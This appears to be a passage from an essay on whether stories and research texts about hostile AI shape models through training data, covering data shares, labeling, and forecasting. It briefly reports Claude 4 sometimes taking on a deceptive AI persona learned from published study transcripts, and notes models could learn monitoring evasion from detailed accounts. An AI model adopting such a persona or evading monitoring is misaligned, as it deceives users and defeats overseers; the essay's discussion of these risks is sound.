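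The argument that post-training overrides what models read earlier is weaker than it was in 2025. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, and the earlier reading still made a large difference, although companies' post-training is much more thorough. The argument that a single story is too small a share of the training data to matter still holds. A 50,000-token scenario makes up one part in ten million of a 500-billion-token training set, and Tice and colleagues added 100,000 times as much text to get their results. Copies and discussions of a famous scenario would increase its share, but not by nearly that much. Novelists therefore have no good reason to avoid writing about hostile AI for fear of helping to create it.

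Researchers have more reason to be careful with text about real models. Anthropic found that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own studies, probably because it had learned from the study's published transcripts, and Anthropic had to train this out. Models could also learn to evade monitoring from detailed accounts of how companies do it. People who publish such material can label it so that AI companies know to exclude it from training data, but this works only if the companies look for the label.

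Writing stories about well-behaved AI is no substitute for safety research. One project has received a grant to generate several thousand book-length stories of this kind, in the hope that companies will train on them. Anthropic's results give the idea some support, but Anthropic chose what went into its stories, decided when to use them and measured the effect, while an author who posts a story about a kind robot online has no such control.

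Writers who want to warn the public can at least let readers judge the warning later by stating the conditions for each forecast. For example, they can say that an AI accident has a 30% chance of happening by 2030 if companies keep testing their models as they do now, and a 10% chance if outsiders test every model before release. If governments then require outside tests and no accident happens, readers will know to score the 10% forecast rather than the 30% one.
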